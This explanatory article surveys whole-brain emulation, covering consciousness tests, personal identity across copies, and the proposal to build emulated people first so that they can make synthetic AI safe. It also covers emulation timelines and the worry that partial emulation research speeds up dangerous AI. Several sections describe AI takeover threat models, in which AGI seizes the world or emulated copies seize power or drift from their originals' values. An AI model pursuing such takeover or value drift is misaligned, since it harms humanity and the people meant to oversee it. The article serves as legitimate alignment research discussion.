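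*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) develops the general problem as the "substitution argument". Researchers test a theory of consciousness by comparing its prediction, based on a system's inner workings, with what they infer from the system's reports. If the theory's prediction changes when they substitute a system that works differently inside but gives the same reports, it must conflict with the reports in at least one of the two cases. If the prediction cannot change because it depends only on the reports, no test could prove the theory wrong. IIT faces the first problem with a brain and its emulation, since its predictions for them differ although their reports agree. The paper also argues that continual learning is necessary for consciousness. If so, a frozen emulation, which cannot keep learning, would be unconscious even if it sincerely claimed to be conscious.

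An emulation's reports about its own experience would have some value. If it complained that colours looked dull, that would reveal a fault, because the original person would not have complained. Its claim to be conscious would be produced by the same steps as the original person's claim, whereas a language model can repeat such claims from its training text. A functionalist would consider this excellent evidence that the emulation is conscious. A critic would answer that the steps are the same only in the abstract, and that the two sides disagree about whether abstract sameness is enough for consciousness.

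No instrument can test whether an emulation is conscious. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a theoretical neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that no theory of consciousness is developed enough to justify trusting a measurement, and that one that worked for human brains might not hold for machines. Experts also disagree widely about existing AI. According to *AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 book draft, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems are already conscious, while Chalmers in 2023 gave about a 25% chance of conscious AI within a decade. People may have to decide how to treat an emulation long before anyone can tell whether it feels anything.

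Chalmers predicts that in practice most people will come to accept that emulations are conscious. Once friends and relatives have chips in their brains and behave normally, few will seriously believe that those people are gradually losing conscious experience. He is probably right about how people would react, but they would react the same way if the experience were being lost, because the behavior would still look normal.

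### One scan, two copies

Even if the emulation is conscious, it may not be the same person as the volunteer who was scanned. Chalmers asks readers to imagine a twin who matches them molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and, at that moment, the same experiences, but if someone killed the reader, the twin's survival would not mean the reader had survived. Sharing an organisation is therefore not enough to make two beings the same person, even though it may be enough to give them the same kind of experience.

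Suppose technicians destroy a volunteer's brain in scanning it, then start the resulting emulation on two separate machines. Both copies remember agreeing to the scan, and each has an equal claim to be the volunteer. They cannot both be strictly identical to the volunteer, because then they would be identical to each other, and they are not, since within minutes one may be bored and the other amused.

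On biological theories of personal identity, neither copy is the volunteer, so the problem does not arise. The philosopher Eric Olson, a leading defender of this approach, holds that each of us is a human animal. A scan produces data about the animal, and running that data does not move the animal into a computer.

According to psychological theories of personal identity, people survive when their memories, intentions and character continue in the right way, so a single emulation could be the person whose brain was scanned. Two emulations could not both be that person, because they would be distinct from each other. Derek Parfit, who discussed people splitting in two and "teletransporters" that rebuild travellers from new matter, concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. On his view, the person scanned would be identical to neither copy but would have the relation to each that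 makes survival worth caring about.

Under Michael Cerullo's 2015 theory of branching identity, which keeps the psychological approach, a person can continue in more than one successor. Each copy continues the volunteer's life and is a distinct person from the moment of branching, so deleting one would be a death. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who has proposed a detailed method for scanning preserved brains, emphasizes memories instead. On that view, deleting a copy might be acceptable as long as the memories survive elsewhere.

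Under closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. The table shows what each view implies in four cases, assuming the emulation is conscious.

| View | Brain destroyed, one copy | Brain destroyed, two copies | Gradual replacement | Original survives beside a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Volunteer dies | Volunteer dies | Volunteer probably dies at some stage | Only the biological person is the volunteer |
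| Psychological (Parfit) | Volunteer survives | What matters continues in both | Volunteer survives | What matters continues in both |
| Branching (Cerullo) | Volunteer survives | Volunteer continues as both | Volunteer survives | Volunteer continues as both |
| Closest continuer | Volunteer survives | A tie, so perhaps neither | Volunteer survives | Only the biological person is the volunteer |

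Gradually replacing the brain with silicon poses a problem for biological theories of identity. A living body with a silicon brain might count as the same animal with a very large prosthesis, as a patient with an artificial heart does. On that view, the person would die only when the brain's work moved to a computer elsewhere. Theories that require the brain itself to survive would imply an earlier death, but its timing would be hard to determine.

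Closest-continuer theories have an odd implication when a volunteer is copied twice. The volunteer survives if only the first machine runs, but may not survive if someone in another building switches on the second. It is hard to believe that survival depends on an event that makes no difference to the first copy. Parfit and Cerullo avoid this implication, but both have to give up the ordinary assumption that a person has at most one future.

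In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading makes sense only if a mind is an abstract object that can have many instances, as a novel can have many copies. On that view, two emulations of the same person would pose no problem. But the leading theories of identity all treat a mind as a particular thing. Chalmers does too, so Goldwater judges his defence of uploading unsound.

### Fast and slow replacement

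Chalmers sets out two arguments about survival that lead to opposite conclusions. In the first, a scan leaves Dave's brain unharmed and produces a digital copy, DigiDave. The biological Dave keeps his house and friends, and we would naturally say that he, not DigiDave, is Dave. If DigiDave isn't Dave while the brain is alive, destroying the brain shouldn't turn him into Dave, so on this argument a destructive scan kills Dave.

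In the second, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one month's work kills him, and if none of it does, the fully silicon system at the end is Dave. The surgeons could also do this over hours, minutes or seconds, and no particular speed seems to make the difference between life and death. At the limit, they replace the whole brain at once, which looks much like a destructive scan, so Dave survives a destructive scan too.

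The two arguments cannot both be sound. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply to the first is Parfit's view that Dave survives as both beings. He thinks the pessimist's best reply to the second is that the intermediate stages are essential, because the person survives by continuing from each stage to the next, and an instant copy has no such stages. Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual replacement preserves the person. He leans towards optimism about destructive scanning but would hesitate before undergoing it.

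Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy are equivalent for preserving identity. If they are right, someone who thinks scan-and-copy is fatal should fear gradual replacement as well. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that uploading poses no harder problems of identity than the cases philosophers already discuss in which people move between bodies.

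Nobody has a technique for gradual replacement, and the existing plan for a human brain depends on a destructive scan, the case in which Chalmers is least sure the person survives. A volunteer who accepts his cautious view would be choosing the riskier method because no other is available.

Philosophers are also divided. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a traveller survives a teletransporter that rebuilds them from new matter, and 31% towards the view that the traveller dies. Respondents' theories of personal identity predicted their answers fairly well. Those who held a psychological view favoured survival by 67% to 22%, and those who held a biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%. In a later survey, more philosophers favoured death (40.1%) than survival (35.2%). Neither survey asked about uploading.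 Some philosophers who think a person survives the teletransporter might not think the same of uploading, because they doubt that a computer can be conscious.

### What preservation practitioners expect

In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) put the question to people who work on biostasis, the preservation of people after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. They invited 46 people between April and June 2025 and received 22 responses, mostly from researchers.

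The survey asked what respondents thought of whole-brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming it was carried out optimally. Of the 22 respondents, 13 mostly or fully expected it to be revival with continuity of experience and three leaned that way, for a total of 73%. Four mostly or fully expected it not to be and one leaned that way, for a total of 23%. One was unsure.

On average, they gave emulation a 62% chance of ever being technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025, compared with 53% for repair by molecular machines and 23% for more conventional cell repair. They were asked to assume that technology had advanced as far as necessary and that the storage organisations had survived, so these figures don't estimate a patient's real chances.

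McKenzie and colleagues list many reasons for caution. They recruited respondents through a conference and their own contacts, and practitioners are likely to be more hopeful than other scientists because they chose the field and some have money at stake in it. Several of the team work for or lead preservation organisations. Respondents may have given answers they thought colleagues would like, and the survey did not collect their reasons. It should have offered "mostly" and "fully" as separate options. Some respondents may have had conditions in mind, such as a certain fidelity or brain-like hardware.

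Respondents who would never want biostasis themselves were told to answer as a particular person they knew who had signed up for it. Some of the 22 answers may therefore be guesses about an enthusiast's opinion, which would bias the result towards revival. With so few respondents, each one accounts for 4.5 percentage points. In an earlier survey of cryonicists that McKenzie and colleagues cite, only about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

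One respondent said that "Identity is as identity does". A faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would wake up enthusiastic, and an emulation of a sceptic would be distressed to learn that it was running on a computer. So if the first emulated people said they had survived, that would not settle the question, because they would hold their originals' opinions about uploading, and most volunteers will be enthusiasts.

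### Sharing the original's aims

Whether an emulation has the volunteer's aims is a separate question from whether it is conscious or is the same person. If Seth is right, an emulation could pursue everything the volunteer cared about and feel nothing. It could also do all this and still be a new being, if Olson is right. Even an emulation that counted as the volunteer on every theory might come to want different things, as living people do.

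*What we are is more than what we do* denies that an emulation's aims would be real without the right physical causes behind them. On that view, an emulation on an ordinary computer would only seem to have aims. Its decisions would affect people in the same way whether or not its aims were real.

An emulation's aims are also easier to investigate, because they show in its choices. Testers could compare its decisions with those the volunteer made in life, and watch for drift caused by wrong learning rules or by the discovery that it was running on a machine. They would not need a theory of consciousness or identity to do this.

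Copies of a person could share every general value and still be rivals, because some aims refer to the person who holds them. Two emulations of someone who wants world peace would want the same outcome. But if that person also wants to live in their own house with their own family, each emulation would want that house and family for itself, and the original, if still alive, would be a third rival. The fact that a copy thinks like its original therefore doesn't show that it will serve the original.

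## The proposal to build emulated people before other advanced AI

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building emulated people first and having them work out how to make synthetic AI safe. Synthetic AI is AI that people design or train, such as a language model, rather than copy from a brain. The plan requires emulation to arrive before advanced synthetic AI. It also requires emulated people to start with the originals' aims and keep them while running fast and perhaps becoming more intelligent. There are partial answers to the doubts about aims, but emulation looks so unlikely to arrive first that supporters now usually combine the plan with a halt or slowdown in AI development.

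### From human values to safe AI

Salamon and Shulman present the plan in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. They begin with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Once one such system exists, its owners could make billions of copies, run them on faster hardware and set them to work on improving AI. A system that capable would rearrange the world to suit its goals, and Salamon and Shulman think most changes on that scale would kill everyone. They also think designing goals that avoid this would be hard, because possible goals vary far more than those of people or even animals.

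They suggest emulated people as a safer starting point. Their argument has four steps:

1. An emulated person starts with human values, because the model copies a particular human.
2. A project can choose whom to copy, test the emulation, restart it from a saved state and test it again, then give it a carefully limited job.
3. Emulated people can think much faster than biological people if the hardware allows it.
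4. A project that leads its rivals can use this speed to solve the safety problems of synthetic AI before anyone else builds it.

Proponents base their estimate of a possible lead on the atomic bomb, which they say the United States had four years before the next country. If emulated researchers ran at 1,000 times human speed, a four-year lead would give them 4,000 years of thinking time. A project with that much time would have little reason to cut corners on safety.

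Present estimates of speed are much lower. The 2026 forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the maximum at about five times human speed, so an emulated person could do at most about 20 years of work in four. It also calculates that 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulated people. Over a four-year lead, they would do 400 person-years of work, as much as an institute with 100 biological researchers.

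Running emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed would help more with theory than with experiments. A one-month AI training run would feel like 83 years to them. Salamon and Shulman see an advantage in computers being this slow relative to the researchers, who would have more time to watch the AI they were testing. They cite a joke by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. They suggest that the fall would stop for people who speed up along with their computers.

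Salamon and Shulman treat a world of emulated people as a transitional stage. Emulated researchers could design synthetic AI faster than biological researchers could, so such a world would lead either to synthetic AI or to a lasting end to research. Before then, copies of one person might seize power, or competition might reward job skills at the expense of everything else people value. The stable outcomes they list are human extinction, totalitarianism, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, with or without human control. They think a period with emulated people would probably improve the odds of a good outcome, but they conclude only that speeding up emulation research is worth investigating.

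### Two transitions instead of one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, considers the plan in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists three supposed benefits and his doubts about each. People may understand emulations better than they understand AI, but they would know less about modified emulations, and engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand. Emulations may inherit human values, but this could require higher fidelity than profitable work requires, and humans are often not very nice. The transition to emulations may also be slower than a transition to synthetic AI, which would leave more time to respond but make it more likely that several powers end up competing.

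Bostrom mainly worries that emulation would add a dangerous transition without removing the later transition to synthetic AI. He expects emulations to make the second transition less explosive, because many fast minds would already exist when it began. The gap between the AI and those controlling it would also be smaller. He concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk of both is unclear.

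Suppose, as a made-up example, that going straight to synthetic AI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the transition to emulations has a 10% chance. Building emulations first is then safer only if the later transition to synthetic AI has a risk below about 11%, since the chance of avoiding catastrophe in both transitions would be 0.9 × 0.89, or about 80%. The emulated people would have to cut the risk from synthetic AI almost in half to make up for the danger of creating them.

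Bostrom thinks promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who doubts that humans can learn to control AI by themselves and who expects emulation and synthetic AI to arrive at about the same time.

### Errors in the copy

The first step of the argument assumes that copying a brain copies its owner's values. Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* describes the underlying hypothesis that a system functionally identical to a brain would have all the same psychological features. But in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicted that cruder emulation technology would come first and produce a distorted, only roughly human mind. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* adds that a copy might do some human tasks while being alien in other ways. A company might have little commercial reason to improve such a copy.

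The forum memo argues that even small errors in an emulation could matter. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, change how people process emotions. A difference of one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects cognitive style. By contrast, some patients can still think and speak after losing a lot of brain tissue. The memo infers that an emulation can probably tolerate errors in its moment-to-moment signalling but not in its learning rules, and that uploading might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

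These examples show that personality is sensitive to brain chemistry, but not that values are equally sensitive. People on SSRIs generally still care about their families, and people with either version of COMT can be trustworthy. A supporter can also reply that the project needs someone decent and competent, not an exact copy of the volunteer, and that testers can check for those qualities.

More seriously, errors in an emulation could have larger effects than any drug or gene has in healthy people. According to the memo, faulty learning rules might push an emulation into states that no living brain can reach. Experience with medicines would then be a poor guide to these effects. Testers could catch sudden madness more easily than a slow change in temperament, which matters because the plan would have emulated people work for years.

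### Loyalty to the original

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a faithful copy could remain loyal to its original's wishes. AI safety researchers call a system "aligned" with someone if it pursues what that person wants. According to the post, emulation proves that a more capable mind can be almost perfectly aligned with a less capable one, because a person could in principle run a faster copy of their own brain and the copy would still care about them.

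The post defines two versions of this idea:

- **Weak upload sufficiency:** a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. Even if it became all-powerful, it would protect the original from harm.
- **Strong upload sufficiency:** near-perfect alignment is possible. The emulation could even act as an agent for the wishes the original had before the scan, without giving its own well-being special weight.

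The post's author is confident of the weak version and thinks the strong one is approximately true of some people but not all. The evidence is mostly introspection. The author expects their emulation to feel sentimental about the original and says they would not exploit the emulation. A copy might well turn against someone who forced it to work without reward.

The author also expects an emulation's loyalty to its original to weaken with time. Their experiences would differ, so the emulation would have to keep studying the original to know what they wanted. A destructive scan would kill the original, so the two could not compete for the same house and family, but the emulation would have nobody to study. It could be loyal only to its memory of what the original had wanted, and its own changing values would affect how it interpreted that memory.

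A commenter objected that people's values change over a decade even at normal speed. The author replied that people usually approve of how they have changed and would not want to kill their past selves. This reply supports only the weak version, because people may feel affection for their past selves without carrying out the plans they had then.

The "more steps" in the title are those that someone without a brain scanner would need to take. The author suspects that any smarter AI aligned with a person would have to contain something like an emulation of them, and therefore proposes training an AI from scratch to predict a person's actions from recordings of their brain. The delay between the recordings and the actions would grow during training, so that the AI would have to predict decisions rather than detect ones already made.

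One objection is that predicting someone can take more intelligence than being them. Training might therefore produce a system that is more intelligent than the person and only imitates them well. Yudkowsky compares such a system to an alien actress. The author replies that with enough brain data, simulating the person could become the easiest way to predict them. Even then, accurate predictions would not show that the AI was an emulation rather than a simulation.

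Loyalty to one person also does little to protect everyone else. Another commenter described meeting a charming executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and argued that an AI with such a person's values would threaten humanity. The author proposes emulating more than ten people so that the others can restrain anyone dangerous, but this works only if no emulated person gets far ahead of the rest. A project with the large lead that Salamon and Shulman hope for would have to maintain that balance among the people it emulates.

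### Staying sound under strange conditions

According to the forum memo, even a perfect emulation of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy, because its circumstances would be so unusual. For example, there might be many copies of it. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* analyses pressures that could lead such groups to sacrifice their members.

Running faster than everyone else could isolate an emulated person. At 1,000 times human speed, a biological colleague's one-second pause would feel like almost 17 minutes to them. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* concedes that someone might go insane if they ran 10,000 times faster than everything around them, but says any competent plan would avoid this. Emulated people could keep one another company at the same speed, or slow down to talk to outsiders. At five times human speed, the isolation would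 be mild, but emulated researchers would also have only a modest advantage over biological ones.

Operators could prevent drift by restarting emulated people from a saved state, but this would also erase whatever they had learned. If a project restarted its researchers after every month of their own time, 4,000 years of work would become 48,000 separate months, and the researchers would have to start each one by reading their predecessors' notes. This might suit routine checking, but it would be a poor way to develop new theories. Salamon and Shulman also warn that a dictator could use restarts to keep people's goals fixed.

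They accept that moral objections might prevent repeated testing and restarting altogether. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating dangerous AI systems and mistreating those that deserve moral consideration. Emulated people are among the clearest cases where these aims might conflict, because the methods that make them safer to rely on would be cruel or unjust if used on biological people without their consent.

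Enhancing an emulated mind is riskier than speeding it up because enhancement changes the mind itself. If a drug can alter someone's personality, making them much more intelligent could alter it far more. According to the memo, the effects would probably be harder to interpret than those of changing a synthetic AI, where engineers control the design. Salamon and Shulman agree that edited brains could become "inhuman fast". The 2025 post suggests that emulated people could start by writing software tools whose workings they understand instead of editing their brains. This would extend their abilities without changing their values.

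The post accepts that such tools would probably not be enough to compete with synthetic AI. A commenter imagined an organisation that used only faithful emulations competing with a rival that built minds able to hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for a human. The author replied that regulators could ban reckless modification, or that emulated people might learn to improve themselves safely. Both answers require someone to restrain the rival for long enough, so the plan again depends on controlling the pace of AI development.

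### Inspecting a person and a language model

Supporters believe that human behavior is already well understood. The forum memo replies that researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and that they will have put much more effort into designing and testing language models by the time emulations exist.

The comparison with a biological person is less relevant to an emulation, because its operators could record and alter any simulated neuron. They would have access as complete as they have to a language model, but they would not automatically understand what they saw. At 3 to 5 petabytes, an emulation would be roughly 2,000 to 8,000 times the size of a leading language model, which by the memo's figures runs on 8 to 16 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Researchers have also spent years studying the internals of language models, but they have never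 had a human emulation to study.

People judging an emulation from the outside could draw on their experience of how tiredness, flattery and power affect other humans, because an accurate emulation would respond in the same ways. A language model can sound human without sharing the causes of human behaviour, so its familiar manner is weaker evidence of what it will do in a new situation. This comparison favours an unmodified emulation running at ordinary speed, but much of the advantage would disappear once someone enhanced it, because nobody has experience of enhanced people.

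According to the memo, the case for emulation also depends on what kind of AI it is compared with. An emulated person may well be safer than a powerful AI whose goals nobody understands, which is the case that worries Salamon and Shulman, but is not obviously safer than an AI that careful engineers designed to be limited and predictable. The plan therefore loses much of its appeal if alignment research goes well.

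### Which would come first

Timing was already the part of the plan Salamon and Shulman were least sure about. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that asked which approaches were likely to contribute most to human-level AI. None of the respondents among the 100 most cited AI researchers chose emulation, though 46% of another group did.

Forecasts for synthetic AI still vary widely in late 2026. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later median dates of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong track records. Those dates assume that AGI arrives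 before 2100 and use a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The earliest emulation forecasts are about as late as the slow AI forecasts. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons guesses that the first human emulation could exist by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He calls this optimistic, says it depends on success with a much smaller brain, and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. According to the memo, he seems to mean a generic brain rather than a particular person's, which would not be enough for a plan that depends on choosing someone trustworthy. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated the date by running a model many times with randomly chosen assumptions. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives his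 median as 2064. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave a median of 2125.

Emulation therefore has a realistic chance of coming first only if the slowest forecasts for AI and the most optimistic ones for emulation are both right. On the faster AI forecasts, synthetic AI arrives at least 15 years before emulation, unless it speeds up work on emulation.

Salamon and Shulman mentioned that a partly controlled AI could help build emulations, and that the emulated people could then design more advanced AI safely. But unless someone stopped it, AI would keep improving during the six months to a year or more that the memo allows for this, and emulated people would cost far more to run than AI doing the same work. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* therefore expresses hope for a pause in the more dangerous kinds of AI research. Without one, it says, emulated people would have to work out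 quickly how to improve themselves without losing their values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a finished emulation would help but argues that partial progress would speed up dangerous AI.

Calls to control the pace of AI became much more prominent in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about pacing. Later that month, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The emulation plan would need a much stronger measure than Amodei's steps, a halt by every leading developer for at least as long as it takes to build an emulation.

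### The value of arriving sooner during a halt

The forum memo calculates how much speeding up emulation would be worth during a global halt that might collapse. Let h be the halt's hazard rate, the chance per month that it collapses given that it has lasted so far. If an emulation takes T months to build, the chance that the halt lasts that long is e^(−hT).

Now suppose that earlier research lets a project finish in month T instead of month T + Δ. Those Δ months matter only if the halt would have collapsed between the two dates. The probability of that is

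e^(−hT) − e^(−h(T + Δ)) ≈ hΔe^(−hT)

if hΔ is small. The value is greatest when h = 1/T, so that the halt's expected length equals the build time. It is then Δ/(eT). With a saving of 0.3 months and a build time of 12 months, this gives 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%.

| Expected length of the halt | Chance it lasts 12 months | Value of arriving 0.3 months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
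| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.1% |

A very fragile halt will probably collapse before the emulation is ready, and a very stable one will probably last long enough, with or without the extra research. The memo uses 0.3% as a typical value because the halt is unlikely to have exactly the length that makes speed most useful.

Most of the inputs are guesses. The 0.3-month saving is the memo's estimate of what $100 million would buy if AGI were five years away. It assumes that all emulation research before AGI would save only one month, and that the $100 million would account for about 30% of that research. The 12-month build time is also a rough estimate. The constant hazard rate is a simplification, since a halt might become more stable over time or harder to enforce as computing gets cheaper.

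To estimate the value of the investment, the memo also uses rough guesses of a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10% chance that the world would agree to a halt if so, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in existential risk if emulations arrived before the halt collapsed. Multiplying these by 0.3% gives a risk reduction of three in a million for $100 million. Replacing each 10% with 30% would make the result 27 times larger, so the calculation is useful for showing which assumptions matter but not for its final figure.

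The low percentages measure the value of spending more in advance, not the chance that the plan works. If the halt had an expected length of 12 months, an emulation that took 12 months to complete would still have a 37% chance of being ready before the halt ended.

The build time also assumes help from AI at about the level of AGI, so the halt would have to begin after such AI exists but before anything much more dangerous does. The halt would also have to last long enough. If it began today, had a constant hazard of ending, and had an expected length of one year, it would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of lasting the 20 years that an emulation might take to build. An even chance would require an expected length of about 29 years.

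### An emulation as a specimen of human values

In a more modest proposal, researchers would study an emulation as a working example of human values and use what they learned to train synthetic AI. This would take fewer emulations, and they would not have to compete with AI or be put in charge of anything. According to the memo, even this is unnecessary, because language models have already learned a great deal about human values from text and researchers can interview living people, which, unlike emulating them, does not kill them.

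The poor results of behavioural copies weaken the first part of that reply, because they suggest that what people write is an imperfect guide to what they would do. Living people are a better source, but they remember earlier questions. Researchers could give an emulation the same decision a thousand times from the same saved state, changing one detail each time, and trace how each change affected its choice.

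Some of these experiments might work with a frozen emulation, since a quick judgement doesn't require lasting memories. In the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, the author suggests running a person's emulation for only 20 seconds at a time, to warn the person about a reasoning step they would soon regret. This would need an emulation made without destroying the person's brain, such as the learned kind the post proposes.

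One emulation would represent only one person's values, so researchers would need to scan many volunteers to learn how people differ. The hardest use would be to find out what someone would value after years of careful thought. The emulation would have to model accurately how the brain learns and run for a long time, and nobody could check the answer against the original person, who would have died without doing that thinking.

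## The argument that emulation research speeds up dangerous AI

Researchers trying to emulate a human brain would learn how parts of it work long before they could emulate the whole. Some AI safety researchers fear that AI developers would use that knowledge before an emulation was finished. A 2026 forum essay argues this at length, accepting that a finished emulation would probably be worth its risks but concluding that research towards one is harmful by default because the dangerous by-products come first. The argument is strong against a project that gets most of the way to a human emulation. It is weaker against brain mapping alone, and neuroscience has so far contributed little to modern AI.

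### How a partial emulation could help AI developers

The essay's author counts as a partial emulation anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains capable. A working piece of cortex would qualify, and so would a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron. The author also includes the tools and knowledge needed to make such things. The argument has four steps:

1. Parts of the brain differ greatly in how hard they are to copy. Some circuits repeat across the brain and others occur only once, and some processes take milliseconds while others take days. Researchers will therefore succeed with some parts long before others.
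2. Some of the parts they copy early will be useful for AI, especially the rules by which neurons learn.
3. AI developers are better equipped than neuroscientists to exploit such a part. They can enlarge it, combine it with other software and train it.
4. The resulting AI would have some of a brain's abilities without everything that gives people their values.

On this view, solving only part of the problem, say anywhere from 5% to 95%, makes the world more dangerous, and a project is much more likely to stall in that range than to finish. The author does not expect ordinary neuroscience to produce dangerous parts soon, but thinks emulation research would because it aims to produce them.

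Emulation research could speed up dangerous AI through a mouse emulation, for example, which most plans require before a human one. The mouse emulation would be harmless in itself, but a company could multiply the emulated cortex many times over and train the result. One critic replied that AI companies are improving their systems quickly anyway, so a leak would hardly matter. The author answered that people want emulations because they expect emulations to do something AI cannot, such as improve their own intelligence. If they are right, the project will have produced software with a new ability before it finishes, and others could take that software.

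This answer counters the hope that an emulated person would become superintelligent and stop dangerous AI. It is weaker against more modest plans, because an emulated person with no ability that AI lacks could still be useful for checking AI's work, if people had better reasons to trust the emulation than the AI.

Bostrom raised this worry before the essay did. In *Superintelligence*, he used the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology strongly tends to lead to another. He feared that a push for emulation might produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person. According to one account of early workshops on AI risk, everyone present wished that uploads could come first, but nobody could see how to make them without first enabling brain-inspired AI, which would have neither a human upbringing nor accurate human emotions.

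The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists the same risk in its profile of whole-brain emulation, but suggests that limits on scanning and simulation are more likely to hold the field back than a lack of knowledge. That may be right for an emulation that doesn't learn. One that learns also needs rules of plasticity that nobody knows, and those are the findings of most concern in the essay.

### Secrecy, blind copying and frozen emulations

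The essay's author considers three ways to avoid helping AI developers and rejects them all.

The author thinks it is implausible that such a long and complex project could keep everything secret until the emulation worked, because staff change jobs and outsiders learn a lot just from hearing that something is possible. The author cites AI safety research as a precedent, saying that isolated groups made too little progress and groups that published helped AI developers. The project's size would also make secrecy harder. The forum memo discussed earlier estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take 1,500 to 4,000 workers at its peak. But most of them would not need to know how neurons learn, so a much smaller group could hold the most sensitive findings.

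A project that tried to copy the brain without understanding it would still have to leave some details out, so it would have to find out which ones matter. It would also test its methods on small pieces of brain first, since any method that can copy a whole brain can copy a piece of cortex sooner. With a scanner that recorded every atom, researchers could skip these steps, run the result, and disband without publishing if it failed. The author admits to asserting much of this without argument.

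One critic objects that having a copy of a brain is very different from understanding it. Researchers can read every number inside a language model, yet this has not given them a theory of intelligence. This is a good reason to doubt that a scan would reveal how the brain works. But the objection does not fully answer the essay, because a developer could train a copied piece of cortex without knowing why it works.

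Finally, a project could avoid discovering the learning rules by leaving out plasticity. The resulting frozen emulation might match a person for 30 seconds but not for ten minutes. The author expects it to be about as useful as existing language models.

One commenter suggested having many of these 30-second people work together, each handing parts of a problem to others. The essay's author agreed that an approach based on wiring would be somewhat safer, but asked how such people would improve on AI that can run for longer. The 30-second people might give a more reliable sample of human reactions but, like emulated researchers restarted every month, would be poorly suited to developing new theories.

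### Filling gaps with machine learning

No project will be able to measure everything in a human brain. According to the 2025 survey of the field, it will probably never be possible to record individual cells across a living human brain. Modellers could fill the gaps with machine learning, adjusting the unknown parts until the whole model performs well.

The essay argues that this undermines the main reason to trust an emulation, which is that it was copied from a human. Many mechanisms can make a model competent, and few of them are human. Suppose a model behaves exactly like a particular person for 30 seconds, but its builders did not know how human neurons learn, so they trained a substitute that learns about as well. Every experience would then change the model in a slightly inhuman way, and it would gradually become an alien intelligence that began with a person's memories. The builders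 would also have shown AI developers how to turn an incomplete brain model into a capable system.

In trained models of the fly's visual system, for example, good performance did not determine which direction of motion one type of neuron preferred, even though the wiring was known. Good performance is therefore unlikely to determine how experience changes a person's sympathies.

Fitting a missing parameter to performance on a task is riskier than fitting it to measurements of human neurons, because only the measurements keep the model tied to human biology. Rules that predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure would help too, and the best example so far is the link between synapse size and strength in mouse cortex. According to the essay, this link recovers only one electrical property. Slower changes, such as those in gene activity and cell shape, would be harder to infer, and learning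 over hours and days depends on them. Modellers are therefore most likely to have to guess at the parts of a model that determine whether its values last.

### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain's drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, shares the fear of brain-inspired AI and agrees with the essay about projects that aim at full human emulation. But he argued in 2023 that connectomics on its own would make AI safer, and he defended that view in reply to the essay.

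His case depends on dividing the brain into two parts. He thinks the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that discovering it would be dangerous. The other part, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, includes the hypothalamus and contains the innate drives that make people seek company or feel compassion. It consists of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own job. If researchers knew how these circuits make people care about one another, engineers might be able to give an AI similar motives.

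Byrnes estimates that biologists work out about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 2,000 groups would take two centuries. A connectome would show how all the groups connect, so researchers could choose the most important ones to study first. Byrnes hopes for a basic human connectome around 2040 or 2050.

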